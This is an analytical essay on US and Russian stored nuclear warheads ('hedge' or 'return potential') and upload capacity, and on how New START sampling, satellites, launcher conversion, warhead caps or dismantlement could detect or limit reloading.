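If engineers find a serious flaw in type A, the country needs 120 stored Bs to keep 200 working warheads on its missiles. If the flaw is in type B, it needs 80 stored As. It cannot know in advance which type will fail, so its technical hedge is

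120 + 80 = 200

Now suppose that both types work, but a rival is building up its arsenal and the government wants 300 deployed warheads. It can take the 100 more it needs, of either type, from the 200 in storage. A stored B can therefore replace a faulty A or fill an empty place next to a working one.

It cannot do both. If type A fails during the rival's buildup, the country needs 300 type B warheads. It has 80 on missiles, so it must have 220 in storage. If type B fails instead, it needs 300 type A warheads and must have 180 in storage. To be ready for either case, it has to store 400 warheads.

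| What the country prepares for | Stored warheads |
|---|---|
| Failure of one type | 200 |
| Growth from 200 deployed warheads to 300 | 100 |
| One event or the other, with a shared stock | 200 |
| One event or the other, with a separate stock for each | 300 |
| Both events at once | 400 |

The size of the technical hedge depends on how many warheads of each type the country deploys and how reliable it thinks they are. The size of the geopolitical hedge depends on what rivals might do and how many more warheads the country's missiles could carry. If this country's missiles had room for only one warhead each, it would have no use for a geopolitical hedge but would still want 200 spares as a technical hedge.

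Failures can also affect the missiles and submarines. *The Unruly Hedge*, a late 2001 article by Kristensen, describes a 1991 study in which the American bomber and missile command considered three cases. Communications might break down and leave the ICBMs unable to launch before an attack hit them. Satellites might become able to detect submarines under water. Or a missile or its warhead might have a design flaw. In each case the United States would replace the faulty warheads or put more on the parts of the force that still worked, which requires empty places to mount them as well as stored warheads.

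### American policy since 1994

The Clinton administration made the hedge official policy. Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced a review of U.S. nuclear forces in October 1993 (Nautilus Institute, *1994 Nuclear Posture Review*). His successor, William Perry, presented the results in September 1994 and told reporters, "We want to hedge against a reversal of reform in Russia" (Federation of American Scientists, 1994).

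The review never produced a final report. *Nuclear Forces; Post 1994*, a web page introducing a declassified paper of the same name, attributes this to a revolt inside the Pentagon against the study groups led by Ashton Carter, then an assistant secretary of defense. The groups' work collapsed halfway through. An advisory group wrote the paper for the head of U.S. Strategic Command in July 1994, and it became in effect the blueprint for the review.

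Officials called the policy "lead and hedge". The United States would lead the way in reducing deployed weapons, but would store warheads and keep enough missiles, submarines and bombers to carry them. The Navy shows how this worked. In 2001 it had 18 Trident submarines with 24 missiles each and eight warheads per missile. It planned to keep 14 submarines and load five warheads on each missile:

(18 × 24 × 8) − (14 × 24 × 5) = 3,456 − 1,680 = 1,776

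Most of the 1,776 surplus warheads would go into the hedge, according to Kristensen.

The hedge also included bombers. In 1994 Deputy Defense Secretary John Deutch assured senators that the B-1 would keep no nuclear capability. Documents released under the Freedom of Information Act show that the Air Force approved a plan in October 1998 to return the B-1 to nuclear missions within six months. Strategic Command's secret reserve held spare bombs for the B-1.

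In May 1995 Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to negotiate on the "transparency and irreversibility" of nuclear reductions, which would probably have meant inspecting and destroying stored warheads. Yet a secret Clinton directive made the hedge one of four principles for arms control after START II, alongside deterrence, stability and equivalence. Strategic Command tried to satisfy both aims in a 1996 paper. It wanted both countries to eliminate stored warheads and the United States to keep as many missiles, submarines and bombers as possible, since no new ones were planned.

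President Bush announced deeper cuts in November 2001 and spoke of "reducing and destroying" warheads. His national security adviser, Condoleezza Rice, soon corrected him, saying he had meant that the warheads would not be near the places where the military could deploy them.

Weeks later, the administration's Nuclear Posture Review set out the "responsive force" of stored warheads. *National Security and Nuclear Weapons in the 21st Century* (2008), by the U.S. Departments of Defense and Energy, explains that the reasoning had also changed since 1994. Planners no longer sized the force around a particular enemy and instead prepared for a range of dangers, including unexpected ones. The United States would keep the ability to deploy more warheads in case Russia or another military power grew stronger or turned hostile again.

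This open-ended purpose did not prevent reductions. A joint study in 2004 recommended cutting the whole stockpile by more than 40 percent by 2012, and Bush approved the cut. Congress had pushed the administration to act, according to the Arms Control Association's *What's Behind Bush's Nuclear Cuts?*.

The Obama administration kept the hedge in its 2010 review, partly so that it could shift warheads from one part of the force to another if a technical problem or a new vulnerability appeared. That July, General Kevin Chilton, then head of Strategic Command, defended the size of the reserve before Congress. The Heritage Foundation's *Disarm Now, Ask Questions Later* quotes him as saying that the non-deployed part of the arsenal allowed for technical failures and geopolitical changes.

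Obama's June 2013 guidance on nuclear war planning combined the two purposes. Kristensen, in *Falling Short of Prague*, interprets it to mean that the United States needed only enough stored warheads to cover technical failures. Those warheads could also be used to enlarge the force if relations worsened, so the Pentagon did not need a second stock. The invented country would then need 200 stored warheads instead of 300. But a technical failure during a confrontation could use up the warheads meant for expansion.

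The guidance also concluded that the United States could be secure with up to a third fewer deployed warheads than New START allowed. If the United States and Russia had both made that cut, about 500 warheads would have come off American missiles, and most would probably have gone into the hedge. A policy intended to shrink the hedge could thus have enlarged it at first.

The most recent detailed public statement is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), from the last months of the Biden administration. It requires a nuclear enterprise able to manage geopolitical, technological, operational and programmatic risks (delays and failures in replacing old weapons). It does not discuss stored warheads directly, but it requires the Pentagon to keep reviewing whether the size of the force should change. According to the Arms Control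 Association, the 2020 version did not mention a possible increase.

In February 2026 it was still unclear whether the second Trump administration would carry out its own posture review. That August, Kseniia Loginova reported in the Russian newspaper Izvestia (*Игра с огнем*, "Playing with Fire", 2026) that the Pentagon was revising its nuclear strategy and putting more weight on shorter-range weapons.

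### The size of the American reserve

Before START I, only about 5 percent of the American stockpile was classed as inactive, the category for incomplete warheads. The reserve grew as START I took missiles out of service and left their warheads intact. It has since shrunk by more than half.

| Date | Stored warheads | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | About 5,000 | Arms Control Association estimate |
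| 2010 | About 3,000 | Official stockpile of 5,113, minus about 2,100 deployed strategic warheads |
| 2016 | At most 3,100 | FAS stockpile estimate of 4,500, minus 1,367 warheads counted under New START |
| September 2023 | About 1,980 | Official stockpile of 3,748, minus an estimated 1,770 deployed |
| January 2024 | About 1,940 | Kristensen and Korda |
| February 2026 | About 1,930 | Kristensen and colleagues |

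The entries for 2010 and 2016 were calculated by subtraction from published totals. Both are somewhat too high, because the first includes bombs deployed in Europe and the second includes most of the weapons at bomber bases, which New START did not count. The last two entries are only partly independent of the official disclosure. Kristensen and Korda (*United States nuclear forces*, 2024) estimated the stockpile at 3,708 warheads before the government published a figure 40 higher.

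In 2001 Kristensen warned that within ten years treaties might cover less than a quarter of American warheads. But New START's first count, in February 2011, covered 1,800 warheads, about 35 percent of the stockpile announced the year before, and by 2023 the share was about 38 percent. Kristensen had assumed that the government would keep nearly all the warheads it removed from missiles, but in 2004 it decided not to.

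The hedge does not include the roughly 1,342 retired warheads waiting for the Energy Department to take them apart. Dismantlement has slowed from more than 1,000 warheads a year in the 1990s to 69 in 2023. At that pace, dismantling them all would take another 19 years. Some of the delay is useful because the United States builds its newer weapons partly from older ones. The B61-12 bomb, for example, contains a modified version of the nuclear components of the B61-4.

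### Storage as a substitute for production

During the Cold War the United States relied on its factories, rather than a large reserve of warheads, for emergencies. The Defense and Energy Departments explained in 2008 that American warheads had a planned service life of about 10 to 15 years, and that the weapons complex routinely replaced them with new designs. When a type developed a serious fault, the factories could fix it quickly. Losing one type would also have mattered less because the deployed force was so large.

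That system ended within a few years. In 1989 the government shut the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, which made *pits*, the plutonium cores of nuclear weapons. President George H. W. Bush halted the development and production of new warheads in 1991 and 1992, and Clinton announced an indefinite moratorium on nuclear tests in 1993. The two departments called the reserve "a direct result" of these events and the factories' subsequent decline.

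A simple calculation shows how production and storage can replace each other:

stored warheads needed = warheads to replace − (yearly output × years available)

Suppose a fault disables 400 warheads, the number the United States has on its ICBMs, and the government wants to replace them within two years.

| New warheads per year | Made in two years | Needed from storage |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 380 |
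| 80 | 160 | 240 |
| 200 | 400 | 0 |

The first row uses the American capacity for making pits in 2008, about ten a year at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. The second uses 80 a year, the most that the two departments thought Los Alamos could reach after an expansion. Even at that rate, a country that wanted all 400 replacements within two years would have to store 240 warheads. If it could wait five years, it would need no stored warheads. A country might accept that wait for a geopolitical hedge, since large buildups also take years, but a sudden technical failure would leave a gap in the force until the new warheads arrived.

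The calculation also assumes that each new pit becomes a finished warhead without delay and that the factories have no other work, though in practice they would already be replacing aging warheads. A country can shorten the wait by reusing old pits, but only if it has kept them.

The 2008 paper nevertheless argued that a working production complex would permit a smaller hedge. The argument relied partly on a proposed Reliable Replacement Warhead, a design with wider safety margins that would better tolerate aging and small manufacturing errors. The departments wrote that once enough of these were in service, they could retire some or all of the warheads kept in case of technical failure. The first steps would take about ten years and included raising pit production to 30–50 a year, then to 50–80. The departments would keep the old warheads until the new complex had been shown to work.

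The program ended without producing a warhead, and pit production is still far behind those goals. According to *Nuclear Arsenal of the United States* (2026), a page on a military reference website, Los Alamos has made one pit for the stockpile in two years, against a target of 30 a year. This is a weak source for such an important number, but if the number is even roughly right, the United States cannot rely on new production in place of its reserve.

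Russia kept its warhead factories, and in 2001 Kristensen wrote that it could probably make more than 1,000 warheads a year. Soviet designers had given their warheads a shorter life that was harder to extend, so Russia had to keep replacing them. The American departments agreed in 2008 that Russia could produce "significant quantities" each year, but they gave no number. The figure of 1,000 is 25 years old, and it describes capacity, which may be well above what Russia makes. If Russia still has that capacity, it could replace the 400 warheads in the example in about five months.

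A country in that position has less need for a technical hedge, and Russia does store fewer strategic warheads than the United States, about 810. This is weak evidence on its own, because Russia's missiles also have fewer empty places for added warheads. Russia would therefore have less use for a large reserve even if its warhead production were as limited as America's.

### "Return potential": the view from Moscow

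Russian officials and analysts call the American reserve *vozvratny potentsial*, or "return potential", meaning the warheads that the United States has taken off its missiles and bombers and could put back. The phrase emphasizes what the United States could do with the warheads, whatever its reasons for keeping them. For example, a spare meant to replace a faulty warhead could also fill an empty place on a Trident missile.

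Russian critics of START II made this argument about "reconstitution potential" in the 1990s, and Russian negotiators made it again in 2002. Both worried that the cuts could be reversed. Dyakov, Myasnikov and Sokov (2006) write in *Процесс сокращения ядерных вооружений* ("The Process of Nuclear Arms Reduction") that START I's controls had made reductions transparent, predictable and irreversible, and that the Moscow Treaty guaranteed none of this. They feared that arms control would lose all three qualities when START I expired. "Irreversible" goes too far, because START I made reductions harder to reverse but let both countries store the warheads.

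The same Russian analysts explain well why any government might want a hedge. They argue that it is practically impossible to foresee the threats a country will face in 10 or 20 years, and that nuclear powers unsure whether others will acquire the bomb may eliminate their own weapons more slowly. Their reasoning is close to that of the 2001 American review, which they discuss critically.

By 2013, as Kristensen described it, the growing American hedge looked destabilizing to Moscow because the United States might exceed New START's levels and gain an advantage in a crisis. In July 2026 Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva, blamed the treaty's end on the United States' readiness to use its "breakaway nuclear capability". That wording comes from Sputnik's *New START Not Extended Due to US Push to Maintain Nuclear Capability* (2026) and is probably a translation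 of *vozvratny potentsial*. The treaty's text allowed no further extension, so his complaint makes sense only if he meant an informal arrangement to keep its limits. He also acknowledged that the United States was not yet officially discussing an increase in warheads.

Russia stores about 2,600 warheads, including about 1,794 shorter-range ones, which is more than the United States stores. Most of them are not a hedge in the American sense, because Russia is thought to keep its shorter-range warheads routinely in central depots, apart from the missiles, ships and aircraft that would use them. The number of shorter-range warheads is also uncertain. Kristensen and colleagues raised their estimate in 2026 to bring their total closer to one that Strategic Command had published, and they have limited confidence in the new estimate.

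Each country therefore worries about different weapons in the other's storage. Russia objects to warheads that could be put back on American long-range missiles, while the United States has long wanted to know more about Russia's shorter-range weapons. Kristensen argued in 2001 that the United States could hardly persuade Russia to open its depots while keeping thousands of its own warheads hidden.

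### The dispute over size and cost

Critics attacked the hedge from the start. NRDC, an American environmental group that studied nuclear arsenals, called the plan "Cold-War Lite" and said it would cost taxpayers considerably more than making START II's cuts at once and permanently. NRDC also argued that the danger Perry cited, a hostile government in Moscow, was a reason for the United States to speed up the destruction of both sides' weapons, so that such a government would inherit as few as possible.

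This was a strong argument in the 1990s, when Russia had thousands of surplus warheads in poorly funded storage. But it depended on Russia agreeing to verified dismantlement, and the hedge was insurance in case Russia refused or changed course. NRDC's other proposal, that the United States make its own START II cuts irreversible without waiting for Russia, would have given up that insurance.

Kristensen noted in 2016 that when government auditors asked for the analysis of different force sizes behind the 2010 review, Pentagon officials could not produce any documentation of it. The services and Strategic Command had studied options and discussed them at senior meetings, but kept no record of the discussions. The lack of documentation makes it hard for outsiders to check Chilton's statement that the arsenal was exactly what the country needed, though it does not show that the force or its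 reserve was too big.

Kristensen went further in 2013 and argued that the United States could retire many of its stored warheads. On the geopolitical side, he cited the Pentagon's 2012 assessment of a Russian expansion. It found that even a surprise attack by a much larger Russian force would have "little to no" effect on America's ability to retaliate, because submarines at sea would survive. On the technical side, two decades of inspections without nuclear tests had found the warheads reliable, so a sudden failure of a whole type seemed less likely than before.

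The two departments had taken a more pessimistic view of aging warheads in 2008. They agreed that the stockpile was reliable at the time, but each refurbishment moved a warhead further from the design that engineers had tested underground, and the directors of the weapons laboratories worried about the long term. Kristensen, by contrast, thought that new or heavily modified designs were the main threat to confidence in the stockpile. He thought they would also delay reductions, because the military would keep the old warheads until it trusted the new ones.

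Supporters' best new evidence for the hedge was the discovery of three Chinese missile fields with well over 200 silos in total, which the National Institute for Public Policy (2021) cited as proof that needs can change quickly and that a hedge has real value. The Pentagon's 2012 finding does not answer this point because it considered only Russia. But silos take years to build and more years to fill, which gives a rival with working factories time to respond. The United States would have to rely on stored warheads mainly because it lacks those factories.

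Soofer and Costlow (2022) make a different case for the hedge in *An Introduction to the 2020 Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy*. They argue that the ability to upload warheads can itself deter. A rival may decide against a buildup if it expects the United States to match it. The same ability can also encourage a rival to build up, as Russian complaints about return potential suggest, and neither effect is easy to measure.

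Soofer and Costlow nevertheless want to rely less on stored warheads, as do many of the hedge's critics. Like the 2008 paper, they want the United States to pay for a production complex that can respond to new threats. When that paper appeared, Kristensen wrote in *Nuclear Policy Paper Embraces Clinton Era “Lead and Hedge” Strategy* that it seemed focused on hedging and that the "leading" was hard to find. By 2013 he expected cost overruns at the new factories to delay any reserve cuts that depended on those factories.

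## How reloading could be detected and limited

New START used declarations and spot checks to establish how many warheads each side's missiles carried. Twice a year, each side declared its total number of deployed warheads and the number at each missile and submarine base. When the other side's inspectors reached a base, the host declared how many warheads each deployed missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles, which the host could cover. Each side could check up to ten missiles a year this way, according to the State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty*, published in January 2025.

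### How a small sample limits cheating

Russia has about 500 missiles in service, so ten checks a year would reach only 2 percent of them. But Russia would not know in advance which missiles the inspectors would choose. If a share *f* of the missiles carry more RVs than declared, and the inspectors choose *n* missiles at random, the chance that they find at least one violation is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

The table assumes ten checks a year and two extra warheads on each overloaded missile.

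| Overloaded missiles | Extra warheads | Chance of discovery in one year | Chance in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (1%) | 10 | 10% | 26% |
| 25 (5%) | 50 | 40% | 79% |
| 50 (10%) | 100 | 65% | 96% |
| 100 (20%) | 200 | 89% | More than 99% |

A government could probably hide ten extra warheads for years, but it would gain little from them. Two hundred might be worth having, but inspectors would very likely find some of them within a year. The State Department thought the risk of detection could deter Russia from making false declarations.

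The odds of detection would depend on where the extra warheads were. Inspectors could choose only from the missiles at the base, so they could not check a submarine at sea until it returned. A host could also declare the heavier loads truthfully once inspectors arrived, but the base's total would then differ from the last six-monthly declaration, and the host would have to explain why.

Inspectors had no right to count stored warheads, so they could discover a reload only after it had begun and could not measure how many warheads it might add.

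### Monitoring Russia without inspectors

The two governments paused New START inspections in March 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic (Liang and Kimball, *New START on the Brink*, 2026), and in 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. On 28 February 2023 Russia formally notified the United States that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day. The United States withheld its own data update that March and its notifications from 1 June.

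The notifications had shown when a missile went into storage or a submarine into long maintenance, which takes its warheads out of the count. Without them or the six-monthly totals, American analysts no longer had a declared number to start from. Russia still promised to keep to the limits, and repeated the promise as late as December 2024, but would not discuss American doubts that it was doing so.

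The State Department still had to report to Congress each year on whether Russia was complying. For 2022, it found that Russia was probably under the 1,550-warhead limit at the end of the year. Any excess earlier in the year was not militarily significant, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. For 2024, the department judged that Russia was probably near the limit for long periods and "may have exceeded" it slightly at times. It had high confidence that Russia had not exceeded the limits on a large scale. It called the possible excess a serious compliance concern, but did not find that Russia's violations threatened American national security.

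A small excess over the limit does not necessarily mean that Russia has reloaded anything. A Borei-class submarine returning from long maintenance adds perhaps 64 to 96 warheads to the count at once. A country just under the limit could go over it for a few months only because one submarine returned before another left.

According to FAS, the 2024 finding rested on national technical means, so it gives some idea of what American intelligence could do without inspectors. American intelligence could rule out a large reload but could not determine whether Russia was slightly above or below 1,550. The department acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty either.

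American analysts could also draw on nine years of inspections and twelve years of declarations to learn how Russia normally loaded its missiles. That knowledge becomes less useful each time Russia replaces an old missile with a new one.

In June 2026 Schneider reported a stronger conclusion. He wrote that the State Department had revealed that year that Russia had "likely exceeded" the treaty's central limits more than once over the last few years. He cited no document. The Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026) reproduces in full the speech that Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno gave in Geneva the day after the treaty expired. DiNanno did not make this claim in the speech. He spoke of "serial Russian violations" but did not mention an excess of warheads.

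It is also absent from the remarks of Christopher Yeaw, the assistant secretary responsible for arms control, in the Hudson Institute's *Assistant Secretary of State Christopher Yeaw on the End of the New START Treaty* (2026). Yeaw said on 17 February that the limits had stopped binding Russia before the treaty expired, because Russia had decided to walk away. That remark describes Russia's obligations as Moscow saw them, not how many warheads Russia had deployed.

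Schneider's paraphrase may be inaccurate. In the same sentence, he wrote that the department had revealed Chinese nuclear tests with yields of hundreds of tons, but DiNanno had said that China conducted explosive tests and *prepared* for tests of that size. When a reporter asked Yeaw whether China had carried out any tests of that size, Yeaw had nothing to add.

The department may well have hardened its view of Russia in another document, but the change from its earlier findings would be smaller than it sounds. The reports on 2022 and 2024 had already raised a possible excess in each of those years, so "more than once" adds little. The probability changes from "may have" to "likely". Schneider's sentence does not contradict the finding that any excess was small. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) likewise notes that the annual reports never detected a Russian breakout, although three in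 a row could not confirm that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit.

Schneider himself suspects a much larger reload, arguing that Russia could have used the years without inspections to load far more warheads than Western estimates allow. If that were true in 2024, American intelligence missed a large reload while expressing high confidence that there was none. This is possible, but he offers no direct evidence of it.

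### What satellites can see of a reload

Much of reloading happens outdoors. Satellite images can show guarded convoys on the roads to missile silos, open silo doors with cranes or vehicles beside them, and trucks at a storage site. They can also show which submarines are in port and how long they stay, but not how many RVs a crew has put under a missile's shroud.

Crews also visit silos and exchange front ends for ordinary maintenance, so the sign of a reload would be an unusual amount of activity. If an air base that normally services a few missiles a month began opening several silos a week, analysts would notice, although they might not know whether the crews were adding warheads or replacing faulty parts.

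Reloading is harder to detect on submarines. Satellite images can show that a submarine has spent eight weeks in port instead of five, but crews can handle warheads inside buildings or under covers. For bombers, the images may show trucks bringing weapons to a base. They would probably show less about weapons already in bunkers there, which crews could move to the aircraft in days.

Fast reloading is therefore easier to detect. A country that reloads its whole ICBM force as fast as it can will produce a lot of unusual traffic, while one that adds warheads to each missile when it is due for maintenance anyway could produce almost none. Inspections work better against the slow method, because the overloaded missiles stay in the force for years and inspectors get more chances to pick one. This is probably why the State Department could be so sure about large-scale activity in 2024 and so unsure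 about a small excess.

National technical means include telemetry as well as photographs. The telemetry that the United States collects from Russian flight tests can help show how many RVs a missile type can release, but not how many warheads a missile carries in its silo. New START provided for the two sides to exchange some of this data, and Russia ended that exchange as well.

*A ReSTART for U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (Vaddi and Acton, 2020) argues that watching an adversary's forces closely without its cooperation costs much more than exchanging data and sending inspectors under an agreement.

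### Removing the places or removing the warheads

Better detection gives a government more warning of a reload, but it doesn't reduce the other side's ability to carry one out. The invented country with 100 missiles has one warhead on each missile, room for three, and 200 warheads in storage, so it could load all 200 even if other governments would detect it. To reduce upload potential, a treaty has to remove either the empty places on the missiles or the stored warheads that could fill them.

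| Measure | Deployed warheads | Empty places | Stored warheads | Upload potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Scrap 50 missiles and put two warheads on each of the others | 100 | 50 | 200 | 50 |
| Refit every missile to hold only one warhead | 100 | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Cap all warheads, deployed and stored, at 150 | 100 | 200 | 50 | 50 |
| Dismantle every stored warhead | 100 | 200 | 0 | 0 |

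Upload potential need not stay at zero, because the country could build new platforms for its missiles or new warheads for the empty places. How long each measure lasts therefore depends on what its factories can make.

### Scrapping missiles and launchers

Destroying missiles and launchers is the easiest of these measures to check, because silos and submarines are large enough for satellites to count. It is also routine. In 2024 the United States used up or destroyed six Minuteman IIIs and the first stages of eight Tridents. It launched three of the Minutemen in tests, fired two on the ground, and destroyed one under the treaty's procedures. Because it kept 400 Minuteman IIIs deployed, these losses reduced its spares but not the number of empty places. To lower upload potential, a country has to give up deployed missiles or the launchers that could hold more of them.

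Converting a launcher costs less than destroying it, but the other side has to believe the conversion will last. When the United States disabled 56 Trident tubes under New START, it removed some components and fixed a steel closure over each tube. Russia objected that a crew could easily remove the closure and that it stopped inspectors from looking inside. The United States would not let them confirm that the components were gone. Vaddi and Acton think the United States acted in good faith but would probably have made the same complaint if Russia had done this.

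They recommend a method that Russia has already accepted. On four older missile submarines converted to carry cruise missiles, the United States made the tubes shorter and narrower, so that a Trident no longer fits. A new treaty would require this for future conversions, and for the 56 tubes as well if they were to remain uncounted. Inspectors could look into the tubes from above.

The 56 tubes could hold 448 warheads, at eight per missile. In 2025 Congress provided money to convert the tubes back, which suggests that Russia was right to call the original conversion reversible, whether or not the treaty allowed it.

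Bombers have no comparable solution. The Air Force's converted B-52s kept their attachment points for nuclear weapons because conventional weapons use them too. Russia wanted the converted aircraft moved to bases without nuclear facilities, and the United States refused. Vaddi and Acton would accept the existing B-52 conversions, but they would exempt non-nuclear bombers of new types from the limits only if their owner kept them at separate bases. Satellite images could then help check compliance by showing where the aircraft were.

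### Fewer warheads on each missile

A country that scraps missiles may put more warheads on the remaining ones, which makes them more attractive targets. Vaddi and Acton note that many of Russia's missiles in silos carried four, six or even ten warheads in 2020. The United States could expect to destroy each of these missiles with two warheads. In a serious crisis, it would therefore have a reason to strike first, and Russia would have a reason to launch its missiles before they were hit. These incentives would be weaker if each silo held only one warhead, because the attacker would use two warheads to destroy one.

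Vaddi and Acton would like to ban silo-based missiles with multiple warheads, as START II tried to do, but they do not expect Russia to agree. In 2020 these missiles carried almost half of Russia's deployed ICBM warheads, and they let Russia match the United States without paying for as many missiles.

They propose using the treaty's limits instead. New START allowed 1,550 warheads on 700 missiles and bombers, a ratio of 2.2 to 1. Their treaty would set a significantly lower ratio by cutting warheads more steeply than missiles and bombers. Russia would then probably have to put fewer warheads on some of its ICBMs. It might buy fewer heavy Sarmats and rely more on truck-mounted missiles, which are harder to find and destroy.

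This could increase upload potential. Vaddi and Acton suggest no numbers, but they cite the United States' 2013 conclusion that it could safely deploy up to a third fewer warheads. If a treaty cut the limit of 1,550 warheads by a third and kept the limit of 700, the ratio would fall to about 1.5, and each side at the old warhead limit would have to remove about 517 warheads. If it did so by downloading, it would have up to 517 more empty places.

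The United States would very likely end up with more empty warhead places. Its ICBMs already carry one warhead each, so most of the cut would come from Tridents, which have room for eight. Russia would gain empty places if it kept its heavy missiles and downloaded them, but not if it replaced them with smaller ones.

A treaty could avoid this by requiring new platforms on downloaded missiles, as START I did for the Minuteman III, and by letting inspectors watch the old ones being destroyed. That would take money and work at every silo.

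### What ReSTART would and would not change

The rest of Vaddi and Acton's proposal follows New START closely. It would keep the limits on deployed missiles and bombers, on launchers, deployed or not, and on deployed warheads. It would extend these limits to long-range gliding missiles and nuclear-powered torpedoes, two newer kinds of weapon, so that neither side could expand its arsenal outside the treaty. Inspections would work much as before, with slightly more reliance on satellites.

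The proposed treaty would restore the sampling that ended in 2020, and its stricter rule for submarine tubes would deal with one source of American upload potential. But its central limits would leave out warheads in storage, so a country that complied fully could keep enough of them to fill its missiles once the treaty ended.

Vaddi and Acton deliberately proposed narrow negotiations because they feared that adding shorter-range weapons, China or missile defense would make the talks collapse and lose the limits that both sides could accept. Their argument was reasonable in 2020, when New START was in force and negotiators had its text to build on. The present American government wants nearly the opposite. Yeaw divided warheads into six categories, by country (the United States, Russia and China) and by range (intercontinental and shorter-range). New START covered only two of the six, which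 he counted as one of its main flaws.

Even the narrow version would take a long time. In September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" because they would be lengthy and meticulous (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

### A cap on every warhead

A treaty that filled all six of Yeaw's boxes would have to count warheads in storage, since Russia is thought to keep its shorter-range ones there. It could then also limit the hedge. Under a cap on all warheads, the most a country can add to its deployed force is

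total cap − warheads already deployed

The cap has to be low to make much difference. If each country were limited to 3,000 warheads of all kinds, the United States would have to cut about 700 of its roughly 3,700 warheads, and Russia about 1,400 of its roughly 4,400. But Russia could cut only shorter-range weapons and keep all 810 strategic warheads it has in reserve, which would leave its upload potential unchanged.

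To stop a country with 1,550 deployed warheads from adding more than 300, a cap on its total warheads would have to be set at 1,850, which is half the present American stockpile. The United States would then have 300 warheads in reserve, fewer than it now has on its ICBMs, so it could not replace all of those if they failed. This would be a serious risk for a country without working warhead factories.

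The first Trump administration tried a milder version in 2020, offering to extend New START briefly if Russia accepted new verification measures and a freeze on warheads. Russia rejected the package. A freeze would not have reduced upload potential, but it would have stopped either side from making more warheads to fill places that its existing stock could not fill.

Verification is the main obstacle. A warhead can fit in a truck, and satellites cannot count the warheads inside a bunker. Vaddi and Acton expect that limits on shorter-range weapons would need highly intrusive inspections at nuclear bases in Russia, the United States and some allied countries. Designing these inspections would take years of negotiation and joint exercises. The same would apply to stored strategic warheads, and inspectors would still have to worry about undeclared storage sites.

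As a first step, Vaddi and Acton suggest that inspectors confirm the absence of warheads at storage sites that are not in use. The owner has less reason to refuse because inspectors can't learn how a weapon works from an empty room. However, these inspections would not show how many warheads are stored elsewhere.

Unverified promises have a poor record in nuclear arms control. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced large cuts in shorter-range nuclear weapons. The Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, answered with cuts of his own, and Yeltsin reinforced them in 1992. These pledges were not legally binding, and neither side could inspect the other under them. DiNanno said in 2026 that the United States had kept its word while Russia had kept and modernized its weapons, but the pledges provided no agreed evidence for settling such a dispute.

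### Dismantling what comes off the missiles

The United States and Russia came closest to controlling removed warheads on 21 March 1997, when Clinton and Yeltsin agreed in Helsinki on a framework for START III. The treaty would have lowered each side's limit from the 3,000 to 3,500 strategic warheads allowed under START II to between 2,000 and 2,500 by the end of 2007. The presidents' joint statement also called for openness about strategic warhead stocks and for the destruction of warheads. One stated purpose was to prevent a rapid increase in warhead numbers, which reloading would allow.

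Destroying the 2,008 warheads that the United States planned to remove would have met the main complaint of START II's Russian critics, because the United States would have had to find or build other warheads to reload its missiles.

The framework never became a treaty because formal talks had to wait for START II to take effect. Even after the Duma approved START II in 2000, Russia would not bring it into force unless the U.S. Senate approved a set of agreements from 1997, some of which concerned the treaty limiting missile defenses, and the Senate never did. In preliminary talks, Russia also wanted a limit of about 1,500 warheads, while the United States would not go below 2,000. The Bush administration then abandoned the approach and, in the Moscow Treaty, kept its right to store the warheads it removed.

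START III's negotiators would have had to work out how inspectors could confirm that a sealed container entering a dismantlement plant held a real warhead without learning the warhead's design, which its owner wants to keep secret. This is hard because the measurements that would best prove the warhead is real could also reveal its design. The two presidents agreed on the goal and left the method to later talks.

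Dismantling every American warhead in storage or already retired would take 47 years at the 2023 rate, but a little over three at the rate of the 1990s. A treaty that set a deadline for dismantlement would therefore have to come with funding for the dismantlement plants.

Dismantling warheads would also affect the two countries unequally, because Russia can probably replace them much faster than the United States can. If each dismantled 1,000 warheads, the United States might lose that part of its upload potential for decades, and Russia for only a year or two. Unless an agreement limited new production or the total stock, the United States would give up much more than Russia.

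### Verification without visits

FAS assumes that Russia, China and the United States will not let each other's inspectors in any time soon. It proposes "cooperative technical means", an idea that one of its researchers developed with Igor Morić of Princeton University. States would use their own or commercial satellites to check an agreement, and would arrange their forces to make this possible. START I contained a modest version of this, requiring a country to display mobile launchers or bombers in the open, on request, for the other side's satellites to count.

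According to FAS, such a system could verify the number of ICBM and submarine launchers, including mobile ones, and track the number and location of heavy bombers. That would be enough to check New START's limit of 800 launchers and bombers, but it would be much less useful for checking the limit of 1,550 warheads.

FAS cites the US finding that Russia "may" have exceeded the warhead limit in 2024 as evidence of how capable national technical means can be. The finding also shows their limitations, because the United States could not say with certainty that Russia had exceeded the limit. Even that tentative judgment drew on past inspections and declarations, which a new agreement without inspections would not renew.

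Satellites could still support a limit on upload potential if the treaty changed what it counted. Instead of the warheads actually on each missile, it could charge every missile with the most it can carry, much as START I did. Nobody would then need to look under the shroud. Using current estimates, the totals for missiles in service would be

United States: (400 × 3) + (240 × 8) = 3,120

Russia: 1,092 + 928 = 2,020

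Under a limit of 1,550, the United States would have to remove missiles with room for 1,570 warheads, and Russia would have to remove missiles with room for 470. The two sides would also have to agree on each missile's capacity, which Schneider and the FAS researchers dispute.

Such a rule would leave no uncounted places on any missile, and satellites could check most of it. The United States would have to cut more than three times as much as Russia, because it has kept so many lightly loaded missiles. It reportedly turned down a similar Russian proposal in 2002.

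## What happens when the limits lapse

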